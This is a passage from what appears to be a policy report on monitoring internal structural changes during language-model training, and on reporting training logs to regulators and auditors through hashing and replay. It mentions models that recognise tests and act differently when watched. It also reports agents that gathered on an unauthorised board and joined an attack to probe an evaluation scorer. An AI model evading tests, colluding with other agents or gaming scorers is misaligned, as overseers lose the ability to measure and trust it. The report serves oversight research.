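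Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome a record of how a model's structure developed during training. But they object to a separate safety case for pretraining, an idea they find in earlier work, because each stage of training affects the others. In their view, structural evidence would belong in a single safety case that covers the model from its first design decisions until the developer retires it.

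If a monitor raised no alarm, that would be poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a dangerous ability has formed unnoticed. If the monitor catches half of such abilities and rarely gives false alarms, getting no alarm lowers that chance to about 5%. If it catches only one in ten, the chance falls to about 9%. Nobody has measured the catch rate on a large model, so reviewers would not know which figure to use.

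An alarm could be more useful as a reason to doubt an existing safety argument. OpenAI says that when it accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. A developer could include an unexplained structural change among those conditions, so that staff would have to repeat their evaluations after an alarm. Someone writing a dissent report could also use the curves to challenge the training team's claims, but they would need to see every alarm, including those the team has dismissed.

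The training team might write its safety case to explain the alarms away. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development. A developer could make structural alarms harder to explain away by deciding before the run which ones require an evaluation.

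Structural signals may be most useful after something has gone wrong. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks researchers to trace serious misalignment to its cause in training, for example through ablation experiments, which remove one ingredient to see whether the behaviour still forms. Detecting the signals retrospectively would be enough for this, and a false alarm would waste an experiment rather than stop a training run.

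Even in an investigation, ordinary testing is an alternative to a structural curve. If researchers have a reliable test for the behaviour, and it appeared once and stayed, they can find where it began among 1,000 saved checkpoints in about ten tests by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. The curve would help them more if it showed the internal mechanism forming before the behaviour appeared, as Hoogland and colleagues saw with the induction circuit in their two-layer model.

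## What structural signals add to capability evaluations

Ordinary testing is also the main alternative to structural monitoring while a run is going well. A structural statistic is therefore worth having only if developers can learn something from it that they would not learn by spending the same money and staff time on more tests.

### When the frameworks call for tests

In December 2025, METR compared the published safety frameworks of twelve developers. Nine, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, specified when or how often the developer must test its models. Those of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia did not. The usual times for testing are before release, during training and after release.

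Few of these rules would force a test at a particular point in a pretraining run, though an Anthropic rule in force between October 2024 and February 2026 could have. Staff had to check whether a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown more than fourfold since its last full assessment, or whether six months had passed. In the hypothetical run of 15 trillion tokens, a test at 3.75 trillion would be followed by one at the end, about 61 days and three quarters of training later.

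Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. None of these triggers applies to a model in pretraining, and an 81-day run could begin and end between two Risk Reports. Anthropic can still test a model earlier if it chooses.

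OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest level, Critical, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In practice, OpenAI can follow this rule only if it tests unfinished models. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is applying tougher safeguards when it scales up post-training, which follows pretraining.

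The same rule produced the early warning about Astra that led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, the warning came on 7 August, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. Some Astra training continued that month. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

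Behavioural tests warned OpenAI 25 days before it was sure. A structural monitor would have to improve on that. But the warning came late in development, so it doesn't show what tests during pretraining would have found.

### Where tests fall short

Periodic capability evaluations can miss changes that occur between them. A developer testing every few weeks would probably have missed the brief collapse in benchmark scores that the K2 team saw at a single checkpoint.

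Testing more often can lower the quality of evaluations. According to Anthropic (2026), the first version of its policy required evaluations every three months, and staff once finished a round three days late because they were improving their elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, such as by using better prompts or extra training on the task. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

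Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic admitted that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The second technique alone can change an evaluation's result, because a model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, and an attacker can usually try ten times. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

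Models may also recognise tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. If a model recognised 20.6% of tests and never misbehaved in them, but misbehaved 10% of the time otherwise, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 7.9%. The error would be much larger if the model mainly recognised tests of its most dangerous behaviour. In its policy, Anthropic gives the ability to "detect and manipulate testing" as a reason why it can't guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations.

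A structural statistic might help with each of these problems. Developers can compute one far more often than they can run a full evaluation. If a model changed internally but its test scores did not, developers would have a reason to try harder to elicit its capabilities, although the change might also be unrelated to the test. And a model can't alter a statistic computed from its weights, such as the entropy of the weight change, by behaving well during a test. This advantage is smallest in pretraining, when a model has little reason to hide anything. It would matter more during reinforcement learning, where structural monitors have hardly any track record.

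### Choosing when to test

The simplest use of an alarm is to trigger a round of tests. This works only if internal changes coincide with gains in ability, as some do in small models. Baherwani and colleagues transferred most of an ability to an earlier checkpoint by copying attention patterns from a later one, and Howe's precursor heads signaled the copying ability hundreds of steps in advance.

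A fixed schedule may do just as well, though, and the table compares the costs of the two approaches for the hypothetical run. It uses the earlier figure of $29,000 in compute for each round of evaluations. For the alarms, it assumes the highest threshold of the cumulative sum test, which gave an average delay of 36 hours and one false alarm alongside five real changes. It also assumes a cost of $140,000 for the three statistics that need the least compute.

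| Plan | Rounds of tests | Compute | Average wait between a change and the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 13.5 days | 6 | $170,000 | 6.8 days |
| Every 8 days | 10 | $290,000 | 4 days |
| Every 3 days | 27 | $780,000 | 1.5 days |
| After each alarm | 6 | $310,000, including monitoring | 1.5 days, if the monitor detects the change |

Testing every three days would match the alarms for about 2% of the cost of the run, and would also catch abilities that never change a structural statistic. On these figures, most developers should prefer regular testing, particularly because someone also has to build and run the monitor.

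Structural alarms are most useful for deciding when to run slow, expensive tests, while quick automated benchmarks can run on a schedule. A half-trained model may need extra training before each round of evaluation, and some biology and cyber evaluations need outside experts. If a round cost $200,000, 27 rounds would cost $5.4 million and six would cost $1.2 million. Anthropic's experience with rushed elicitation also supports running fewer rounds, since a team that runs 27 in 81 days will not run them carefully.

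Developers also have simpler triggers for capability evaluations than structural signals. Testing after every change in the training data would have caught OLMo-2's jump in mathematics accuracy.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm from the LLC or sharpness shows an evaluation team when something changed, but not which tests to run. The 2RDM at least points to particular examples, and a method called crosscoding can point to changes inside the model.

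Crosscoders build on sparse autoencoders. At each token, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each list as a combination of a few of them. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. If they train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they can't match features across checkpoints. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for several checkpoints, with separate weights for how each checkpoint represents each feature.

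Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied the method to pretraining checkpoints of three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They used the middle layer, a dictionary of 16,384 features and 400 million tokens of each model's training data. They tested subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural noun.

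To measure how much a feature matters at a checkpoint, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero on

log *p*(wrong word) − log *p*(correct word).

If the difference rises, the feature was helping the model choose correctly. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints, so the shares add up to 1. The table shows three features from Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
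|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features tied to fragments of words tended to matter early, and features for whole grammatical categories came later. This is much closer to an explanation than a bend in a curve is. A feature's share doesn't show whether it helped or hurt, because the formula ignores the sign of the effect, so someone still has to look at the features individually.

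Pythia's activations changed sharply between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, while its accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bayazit and colleagues chose which checkpoints to study partly by where accuracy jumped. The jump also came extremely early, and would fall between steps 9 and 270 in the hypothetical run.

Crosscoders are better suited to investigating a change after it happens than to detecting it live, because they need checkpoints from before and after the change. In the hypothetical run, collecting activations for 400 million tokens at three checkpoints would cost only about $1,000 in compute. Training the dictionary would cost more, and a trillion-parameter model would probably need a far larger dictionary. Tracking how a model learns prepositions is also much simpler than detecting an ability to carry out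 cyberattacks, since a dangerous ability may draw on thousands of ordinary features, none of which would look alarming by itself.

### Changes that no test covers

Structural monitoring would add the most for capabilities that have no test. OLMo's accuracy on a grammar test mostly levelled off after about 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion tokens. BLOOM showed much the same pattern after 55 billion tokens. Someone relying only on the test could have concluded that the models had stopped developing.

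It isn't clear what those later changes were. The model was presumably learning other things that a grammar test would not detect but a broader set of tests might. Some of the changes may have had no effect on behaviour.

Developers can use a crosscoder to look for new features without a test. An older measure compares how strongly each of two checkpoints represents a feature, on a scale from 0 (only the earlier checkpoint) to 1 (only the later one). But Bayazit and colleagues found that this measure picked out less meaningful features than their own, which depends on a test. Their method therefore works best for capabilities that developers can already test, where it is least needed.

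Reading the results would also take time. If 5% of a 16,384-feature dictionary were new since the last checkpoint, an analyst would have about 820 features to review, which would take about 68 hours at five minutes each. A language model could draft the descriptions, but someone would still have to decide which features mattered.

There is some demand for this kind of evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In its current policy, Anthropic promises that for models that can automate such research, it will conduct alignment assessments that draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. It also promises to keep detailed logs of AI development and search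 them for training processes that conflict with its published principles. A record of structural changes would fit into either the assessments or the logs. But it could only give reasons to question a model, so it would not help Anthropic rule dangers out.

### If abilities grow smoothly

A monitor for sudden changes adds little if most abilities grow gradually, and Anthropic has relied on the assumption that they do. The first version of its policy called for tests with a safety margin, so that a model would fail them well before a sixfold increase in scale made it dangerous. For one type of risk, staff could not confidently predict the margin and used rough estimates instead. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic judged that this posed minimal risk because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", but said that it might need quantitative predictions later.

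That judgement concerned models in 2024, and growth from one model to the next rather than within a run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly observes that the loss falls predictably as compute and data increase, and that it tracks many useful abilities reasonably well. It adds that models occasionally show abilities nobody had predicted.

A benchmark score can rise smoothly even when a model acquires the underlying abilities abruptly. If a benchmark covers 1,000 skills and the model acquires each one abruptly at a random time, the total score will rise in an almost straight line. Baherwani and colleagues saw such jumps in individual abilities. A safety team would care about perhaps a handful of the 1,000 skills.

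Measured capability can also jump without any abrupt change inside the model, which is worse for structural monitoring. Suppose a cyberattack requires ten consecutive steps, and the model's success rate on each step rises slowly from 50% to 90%. Its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 0.1% to 35%. An evaluation of complete attacks would show a large change, but a detector of sudden internal changes would miss it. An ordinary test of each step would give the best early warning in this case.

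### Gains that come after pretraining

In January 2025, Caputo argued that bigger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains. Several leading companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large runs, and developers were turning to models that spend more computation reasoning about each answer. He was concerned about laws that use the amount of training compute to decide which models to regulate. His argument also applies to a monitor that covers only pretraining, because it would miss whatever a model learned afterwards.

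Nearly all the stops that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning or tool use, which supports his view of where the danger appears. Access to a code interpreter or the internet can also make a model much more capable without changing its weights, and no statistic of the weights could reflect that gain. OpenAI's description of Astra's cyber abilities depends explicitly on the model having the right tools.

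Pretraining still matters, however. Anthropic's chief executive described a six-week delay to a pretraining run as very substantial, which suggests that much depends on it. Reinforcement learning also starts from the base model, and even a skill that the base model has barely begun to acquire may be easier to train later. A record of the internal structure that formed during pretraining could help a team decide what to test for in the next phase.

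Developers could also keep computing the statistics during reinforcement learning. Probe losses would carry over most easily because they need only forward passes on fixed text, and Hennick and Corlouer have tried them on emergent misalignment, which arises in further training. However, a model can become far better at long tasks with tools while its predictions on a fixed set of passages hardly change, so the probe set would have to include records of such tasks. The baseline would also have to come from reinforcement learning runs, where the model's behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

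Compute is not the obstacle to structural monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring of tool use during training and evaluation adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. The 100-checkpoint LLC schedule would add about 3% to the hypothetical pretraining run. OpenAI accepts the larger overhead because its monitors target specific misconduct, such as data theft, and staff can check whether an alert is right.

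### A fair comparison of alarms and schedules

Researchers could compare triggered and scheduled evaluations without touching a frontier run. They would train a mid-sized model, save checkpoints at close intervals and test every one of them for, say, 50 abilities, including 20 that they had planted in the data. This would establish when each ability arrived. They could then replay different plans on the saved checkpoints:

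- tests on a fixed schedule;
- tests after structural alarms, with thresholds chosen beforehand on other runs;
- tests after every change in the data or the learning rate;
- tests at random times.

Each plan should have the same total budget, including staff time and the cost of the monitor. Otherwise the plan with alarms would have an advantage just from its extra resources. Each plan's score would depend on how many abilities it found, how long after they appeared it found them, and how many rounds of tests found nothing.

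If alarms found an ability sooner than scheduled evaluations did in 15 of the 20 planted cases, that would be good evidence for using them. If the two plans were equally good, alarms would come first in at least 15 cases only about 2% of the time. Abilities in the same run may not be independent, so the researchers would need several runs, at least one of which should continue into reinforcement learning.

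The researchers should also hide some of the tests. Suppose the staff who respond to alarms know about only 25 of the 50 abilities. After each alarm, they would inspect the checkpoints and write down what they think the model has learned, and the researchers would compare their answers with the 25 hidden abilities. A second team would spend the same number of hours examining randomly chosen checkpoints. If the first team did not identify more of the hidden abilities than the second, developers would have no reason to expect structural alarms to help them find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

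## Reporting training dynamics to regulators and auditors

Regulators and auditors could use a record of training even if they could not interpret every alarm in it, because they could see what the developer noticed during the run and what it did next. The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois all regulate the largest models, but their rules cover the totals of a training run, such as its compute, and the developer's assessment of the risks. None of them currently requires developers to report a run's loss curve, changes of plan, restarts or alarms.

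### What the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a run of 15 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold if more than about 110 billion parameters are active for each token. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model would use about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in such a run if all its parameters were active.

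EU law already applies during pretraining. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and developers must assess its risks continuously from then on. Developers should estimate their compute before the run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the compute threshold. Those who expect to stay below it should track their compute throughout training. The notification contains one number, the compute estimate to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer estimated it.

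Regulators favour compute totals because they are easy to obtain. The Commission considers compute reasonably easy for developers to estimate, and Caputo notes that governments can also monitor it externally by tracking chips and energy.

Developers also have to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's template for it, the *Model Documentation Form*, has fields for the length of training, compute, energy and number of tokens. It also has fields for the main stages of training (400 words recommended) and the reasons behind key design choices (200 words). A developer could mention 90 rollbacks and a change of data there, but it doesn't have to. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sees most of this documentation only if it asks.

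The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary. Developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, or use other adequate means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Four of its provisions come close to training dynamics:

- Developers run light evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's lifecycle and justify their choice of points. The Code suggests defining them by time, compute or stage of development. These are only examples, so a developer could add a structural alarm.
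- Before putting a model on the market, developers send the AI Office a Model Report. It includes a high-level account of how they trained the model, their reasons for proceeding, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail.
- Developers keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment, and show them to the AI Office on request.
- Teams that evaluate a model, including outside evaluators, receive access to its activations and gradients where appropriate.

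The last provision would let an outside team measure the curvature of a finished model. It does not mention earlier checkpoints, and without those the team could not see how the model's structure developed. The Model Report also comes too late to affect pretraining, since the developer may deliver it on the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith.

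The Code does give a good reason to keep fuller records. Its preamble warns that information leading up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of it. This fairly describes what happens to checkpoints and the logs of abandoned branches.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It could therefore ask for training logs needed to check compliance, but could get them only if the developer had kept them. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed duties on high-risk systems, which are a separate part of the law.

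### What three American states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports about their models, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026.

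California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pretraining alone would leave the hypothetical model just below that threshold, but compute used in later training also counts and could push the total above it.

None of the main documents covers the course of training. In Illinois, the transparency report accompanies the release of a new or substantially modified model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it summarises the developer's risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement. California defines critical safety incidents by events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so an unexplained jump in the 2RDM would not qualify.

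Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York do not require audits, and the Illinois law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. When developers redact information, they must keep an unredacted copy for five years.

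An Illinois auditor would have a clear reason to examine training curves if the developer's framework promised to monitor them. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects a framework must address, including risk assessment, cybersecurity, governance and the internal use of models. It does not list structural monitoring, though a developer could include that under risk assessment.

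| Rules | What developers must report about training | Closest provision to the course of training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Total compute, before or during the run | Tracking compute as it accumulates |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | General description of methods and stages | Evaluations at trigger points; record of key decisions |
| California SB 53 | No training record | Risk assessments |
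| New York RAISE Act | No training record | Risk assessments |
| Illinois SB 315 | No training record | Annual audit against the developer's framework |

A developer can use one document to comply with several of these laws. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to meet both California's law and the EU Code. If OpenAI added a commitment to keep structural records, it would be accountable for that commitment in both California and the EU.

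Federal law could change this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national rules, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He wants the law to require monitoring for misaligned behaviour, such as a model breaking through another organisation's security.

### Voluntary access

Some developers have offered outsiders more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could look at training curves that nobody can see through a public interface. How much this would help structural monitoring depends on whether the terms of access cover pretraining records and let evaluators publish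 what they find.

Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example of what outsiders can do with a developer's records. In its August 2026 report, METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's view, their motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

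The investigation shows that a developer can give sensitive logs to outsiders within weeks, and that the outsiders can reconstruct events from them. But those logs were largely text, which an investigator can read, while a curve of critical sharpness needs far more interpretation. OpenAI also granted access after a public incident, and an unexplained structural change during pretraining would not normally become public.

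### What a report on training dynamics would contain

A useful report would be small. The table lists its parts for the hypothetical run, assuming probe losses on 2,000 passages of 500 tokens every 100 steps and restarts as frequent as the K2 team's.

| Part | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | Loss and gradient norm at every step, including steps the run later abandoned | 8 megabytes |
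| Schedule | Learning rate, batch size, data mix and number format, with the date of each decision | A few pages |
| Restarts | Step abandoned, step resumed, cause and who decided | About 90 entries |
| Statistics | Every value, with its settings and the version of the code | About 80 megabytes, nearly all probe losses |
| Alarms | Rules fixed before the run, every crossing, the explanation and the response | Depends on the thresholds |
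| Evaluations | Checkpoint tested, date and result | A few dozen entries |
| Fingerprints | A short code identifying each checkpoint and each day's log | Under 1 megabyte |

Developers should report each monitor's settings along with its values. An auditor can't interpret an LLC curve without the localisation strength, inverse temperature, step size and number of chains. For the 2RDM, an auditor would need the window length and the probe set. Developers should also record any periods when a monitor was switched off.

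Dates help auditors distinguish planned changes to training from reactions to a problem. If the schedule shows that engineers decided a week beforehand to add mathematical text at step 800,000, a jump in every statistic at that step is unsurprising. If they changed the data two days after an alarm, the auditor would want to know why.

An entry in the alarm log might record that the spectral heat capacity crossed its limit at step 412,000, that the examples with the largest weights were passages of computer code, and that an engineer looked at them after 20 hours. It might also record that no scheduled change explained the jump, and that the team ran a cyber evaluation on the checkpoint from step 424,000 and found no score above its threshold. Someone with no access to the model could judge from this entry whether the response followed the developer's own rules.

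### What an auditor could conclude

An auditor could recompute some of the results independently. The 2RDM needs only the recorded losses, and a laptop can find the eigenvalues of a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix in seconds. The auditor could therefore apply the developer's alarm rule to the raw data and check the log for missing alarms. This is an advantage over critical sharpness and the LLC, which nobody can recompute without the weights.

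Auditors can also check the log against the totals that developers already report. The hypothetical run should take about 810,000 chip-days. If the developer recorded 900,000, the extra 90,000 would equal nine days of the whole cluster, or about 110,000 repeated steps. Each of the 90 rollbacks would have to repeat over 1,200 steps on average, which would be a lot for a team that saved checkpoints every 250 steps. The auditor would have good reason to ask whether the chips had been idle or had trained something else.

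The Commission's documentation form is too coarse for this check because it requires only one significant figure for chip-days. A developer could enter 8 × 10⁵ for anything between 750,000 and 850,000, a difference of ten days of work for the cluster.

An auditor could reasonably judge from a complete log whether the developer had followed its procedures, but could not rule out that a dangerous ability had formed, because nobody knows how many such changes the statistics miss in a large model. A regulator also could not rank developers by their number of alarms, because a company with 50 alarms may have set lower thresholds than a company with two, or searched more thoroughly.

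### Omitted and altered logs

These conclusions depend on the developer keeping the log honestly. A developer could delete an alarm, smooth a curve, leave out a restart, or run a monitor with several settings and report only the result with the fewest alarms.

A cryptographic hash makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short code, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same code. The developer could proceed as follows:

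1. At the end of each day, add a random string to the day's log and compute the hash of the result together with the previous day's hash.
2. Send the hash to the regulator, which stores it with the date.
3. If an audit takes place, hand over the logs and random strings. The auditor recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one.

Because each day's hash includes the previous one, nobody can later remove or alter a day's log without causing a mismatch in every hash after it. The random string stops an outsider from guessing a short log entry and checking the guess against its hash. The regulator learns nothing about the run from the hashes.

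Developers can do the same for checkpoints. Each of the 10,000 chips holds about 1.2 gigabytes of a 12-terabyte checkpoint, and its host machine could hash that share in a second or two. The system then combines these hashes into one.

Hashing can't show whether a log entry is true, because a false entry can be hashed too. A developer would also have up to a day to remove an awkward alarm before the hash went out. Automatic hashing every few minutes would make this harder, but the developer would still control the software that writes the log.

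### Replaying parts of a run

An auditor can test whether a log is true by repeating some of the training. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) develops this idea into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, so the developer would not get to choose which snapshots to record. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those snapshots. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips so that inspectors knew where to look.

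In a replay, the auditor loads one saved checkpoint, including the optimiser's running averages, and trains on the logged data in the logged order until the next checkpoint. If the result matches that checkpoint, the log for that segment is probably accurate. In the hypothetical run, replaying a segment of 1,000 steps costs $39,000 and uses the whole cluster for about two hours.

The table shows the chance of catching a developer who has falsified some of the 1,000 segments, assuming the auditor picks segments at random and every replay of a falsified segment fails.

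| Segments replayed | Price | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $390,000 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | $1.2 million | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | $3.9 million | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |

Random replay is good at detecting widespread falsification, such as training on data other than those declared, but poor at finding a single hidden event. An auditor would do better to reserve some replays for suspicious parts of the run, such as the steps around restarts and alarms.

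Checking the statistics costs much less than replaying the training. An auditor could load the weights from all 1,000 checkpoints and recompute the probe losses. At seven minutes a checkpoint, loading them on 300 chips would take about five days and cost about $70,000, and recomputing the losses would add little to either. If the developer recorded probe losses every 100 steps, this would verify one record in ten. It would also reveal whether the developer had swapped the probe set for an easier one, provided the set's hash was on file before the run.

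Replays of a training run rarely match the original exactly. Computers round every sum, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three-digit arithmetic, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 101. Chips in a large cluster don't always add in the same order, and the differences grow from step to step. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert. The auditor therefore has to accept some mismatch, and a developer could hide small changes within that tolerance.

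*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method for replicating a training run on different hardware. The developer trains in higher precision than the final model needs, rounds after intermediate computations and shares some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. The method replicated training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters. It also slows training, which the developer of a trillion-parameter model would resist.

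*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that doesn't require replaying the training run. A model temporarily predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so an auditor can compare a checkpoint's loss on the batches the developer claims to have used recently with its loss on similar text. The paper also describes how a developer can commit to its random seed beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a data order that produces a convenient result.

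Neither replay nor hashing can detect a run that the developer never declared. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, consider both declared and undeclared runs. The methods they discuss include comparing different ways of measuring compute, monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Illinois already requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

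### Secrecy, security and storage

A full training log is a valuable trade secret because it records the learning rate, the data mix and the mistakes that a competitor would otherwise pay to discover. The EU's confidentiality rules protect documents that developers give to the AI Office, but every additional copy increases the risk of a leak. A probe set may also need protection, especially if it includes passages about weapons.

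Developers could limit the exposure by giving each audience a different amount of detail. The public might see only a summary and a count of alarms. The regulator would hold the hashes and a fuller report, and the auditor would read the raw log on the developer's premises. The EU Code already allows published summaries to leave out sensitive commercial information.

Replay raises a harder problem because it needs the weights. Moving them to the auditor's machines carries the same risk of theft as moving them to a separate monitoring cluster, and few auditors have 10,000 chips. Illinois requires frameworks to describe how developers secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, which discourages copying. The auditor could instead run the replay on the developer's cluster, but would then have to trust the machines and software of the company under audit. Shavit's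 firmware is meant to reduce the need for that trust, though someone would have to build it into the chips and keep it secure.

A set of 1,000 replayable checkpoints takes up 12 petabytes. Storing them would also cost about $240,000 a month, or $14 million over five years, at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint would cut that cost by 90%, but the shortest replayable segment would then be 10,000 steps and would cost $390,000 to replay. A sensible compromise is to keep all the checkpoints for a few months after release, a small selection for longer, and the logs and hashes permanently.

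### Reasons not to look

Rules that require developers to disclose monitoring results can discourage them from monitoring. If a developer records an alarm, decides that it is harmless, and releases a model that later helps someone carry out an attack, the record would be strong evidence against the company in court. A competitor that had never installed the monitor would have no such record to hand over.

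Current rules give developers two reasons to keep structural monitoring out of their formal safety processes. Illinois auditors check a developer against its own framework, so a company that promises structural monitoring can fail an audit that a company that promised less would pass. The EU Code requires developers to keep records of processes that are part of their risk assessment, so a company could run the same monitor as a research project and argue that the requirement did not apply.

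Changes to the rules could reduce these incentives. The rules could require a minimum record from every large developer, consisting of the loss curve, schedule and restarts. Developers need these to manage a run anyway, so none could avoid liability by refusing to collect them. The rules could also protect companies that investigate alarms in good faith. The EU Code takes a small step in this direction by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But broad protection could shield a developer that explained away every alarm, so it should depend on a prompt investigation and a complete log.

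Regulators could also ask developers to state which statistics they did not compute, so that auditors could question those omissions. This would put mild pressure on developers without requiring any particular method.

### No agreed standards

Even willing developers would not produce comparable reports, because there is no standard probe set, no agreed sampler setting for the LLC and no accepted threshold for any structural alarm. The EU Code expects signatories to use at least state-of-the-art evaluation methods, and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond established best practice. The evidence from large models is too thin to support the argument that this already includes structural monitoring, and a regulator who insisted on it would probably get curves that nobody could interpret.

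Auditors lack standards too. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two California bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for the registration and independence of AI auditors. Lehane also proposes that frontier developers write shared standards for monitoring, starting with misaligned behaviour.

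Finding qualified people may be harder than finding suitable rules, because few researchers work on these statistics. Many of those researchers also work with the developers or depend on them for access, which would complicate screening for conflicts of interest.

A regulator could standardise the format of basic training records before anyone settles which structural statistics are worth computing. Loss curves need a common unit, a fixed held-out text and a rule that abandoned steps stay in the file. Restart logs need a standard list of causes. If developers also kept their probe losses and hashed checkpoints, researchers could later apply better statistics to old runs, including those whose models had since caused trouble.
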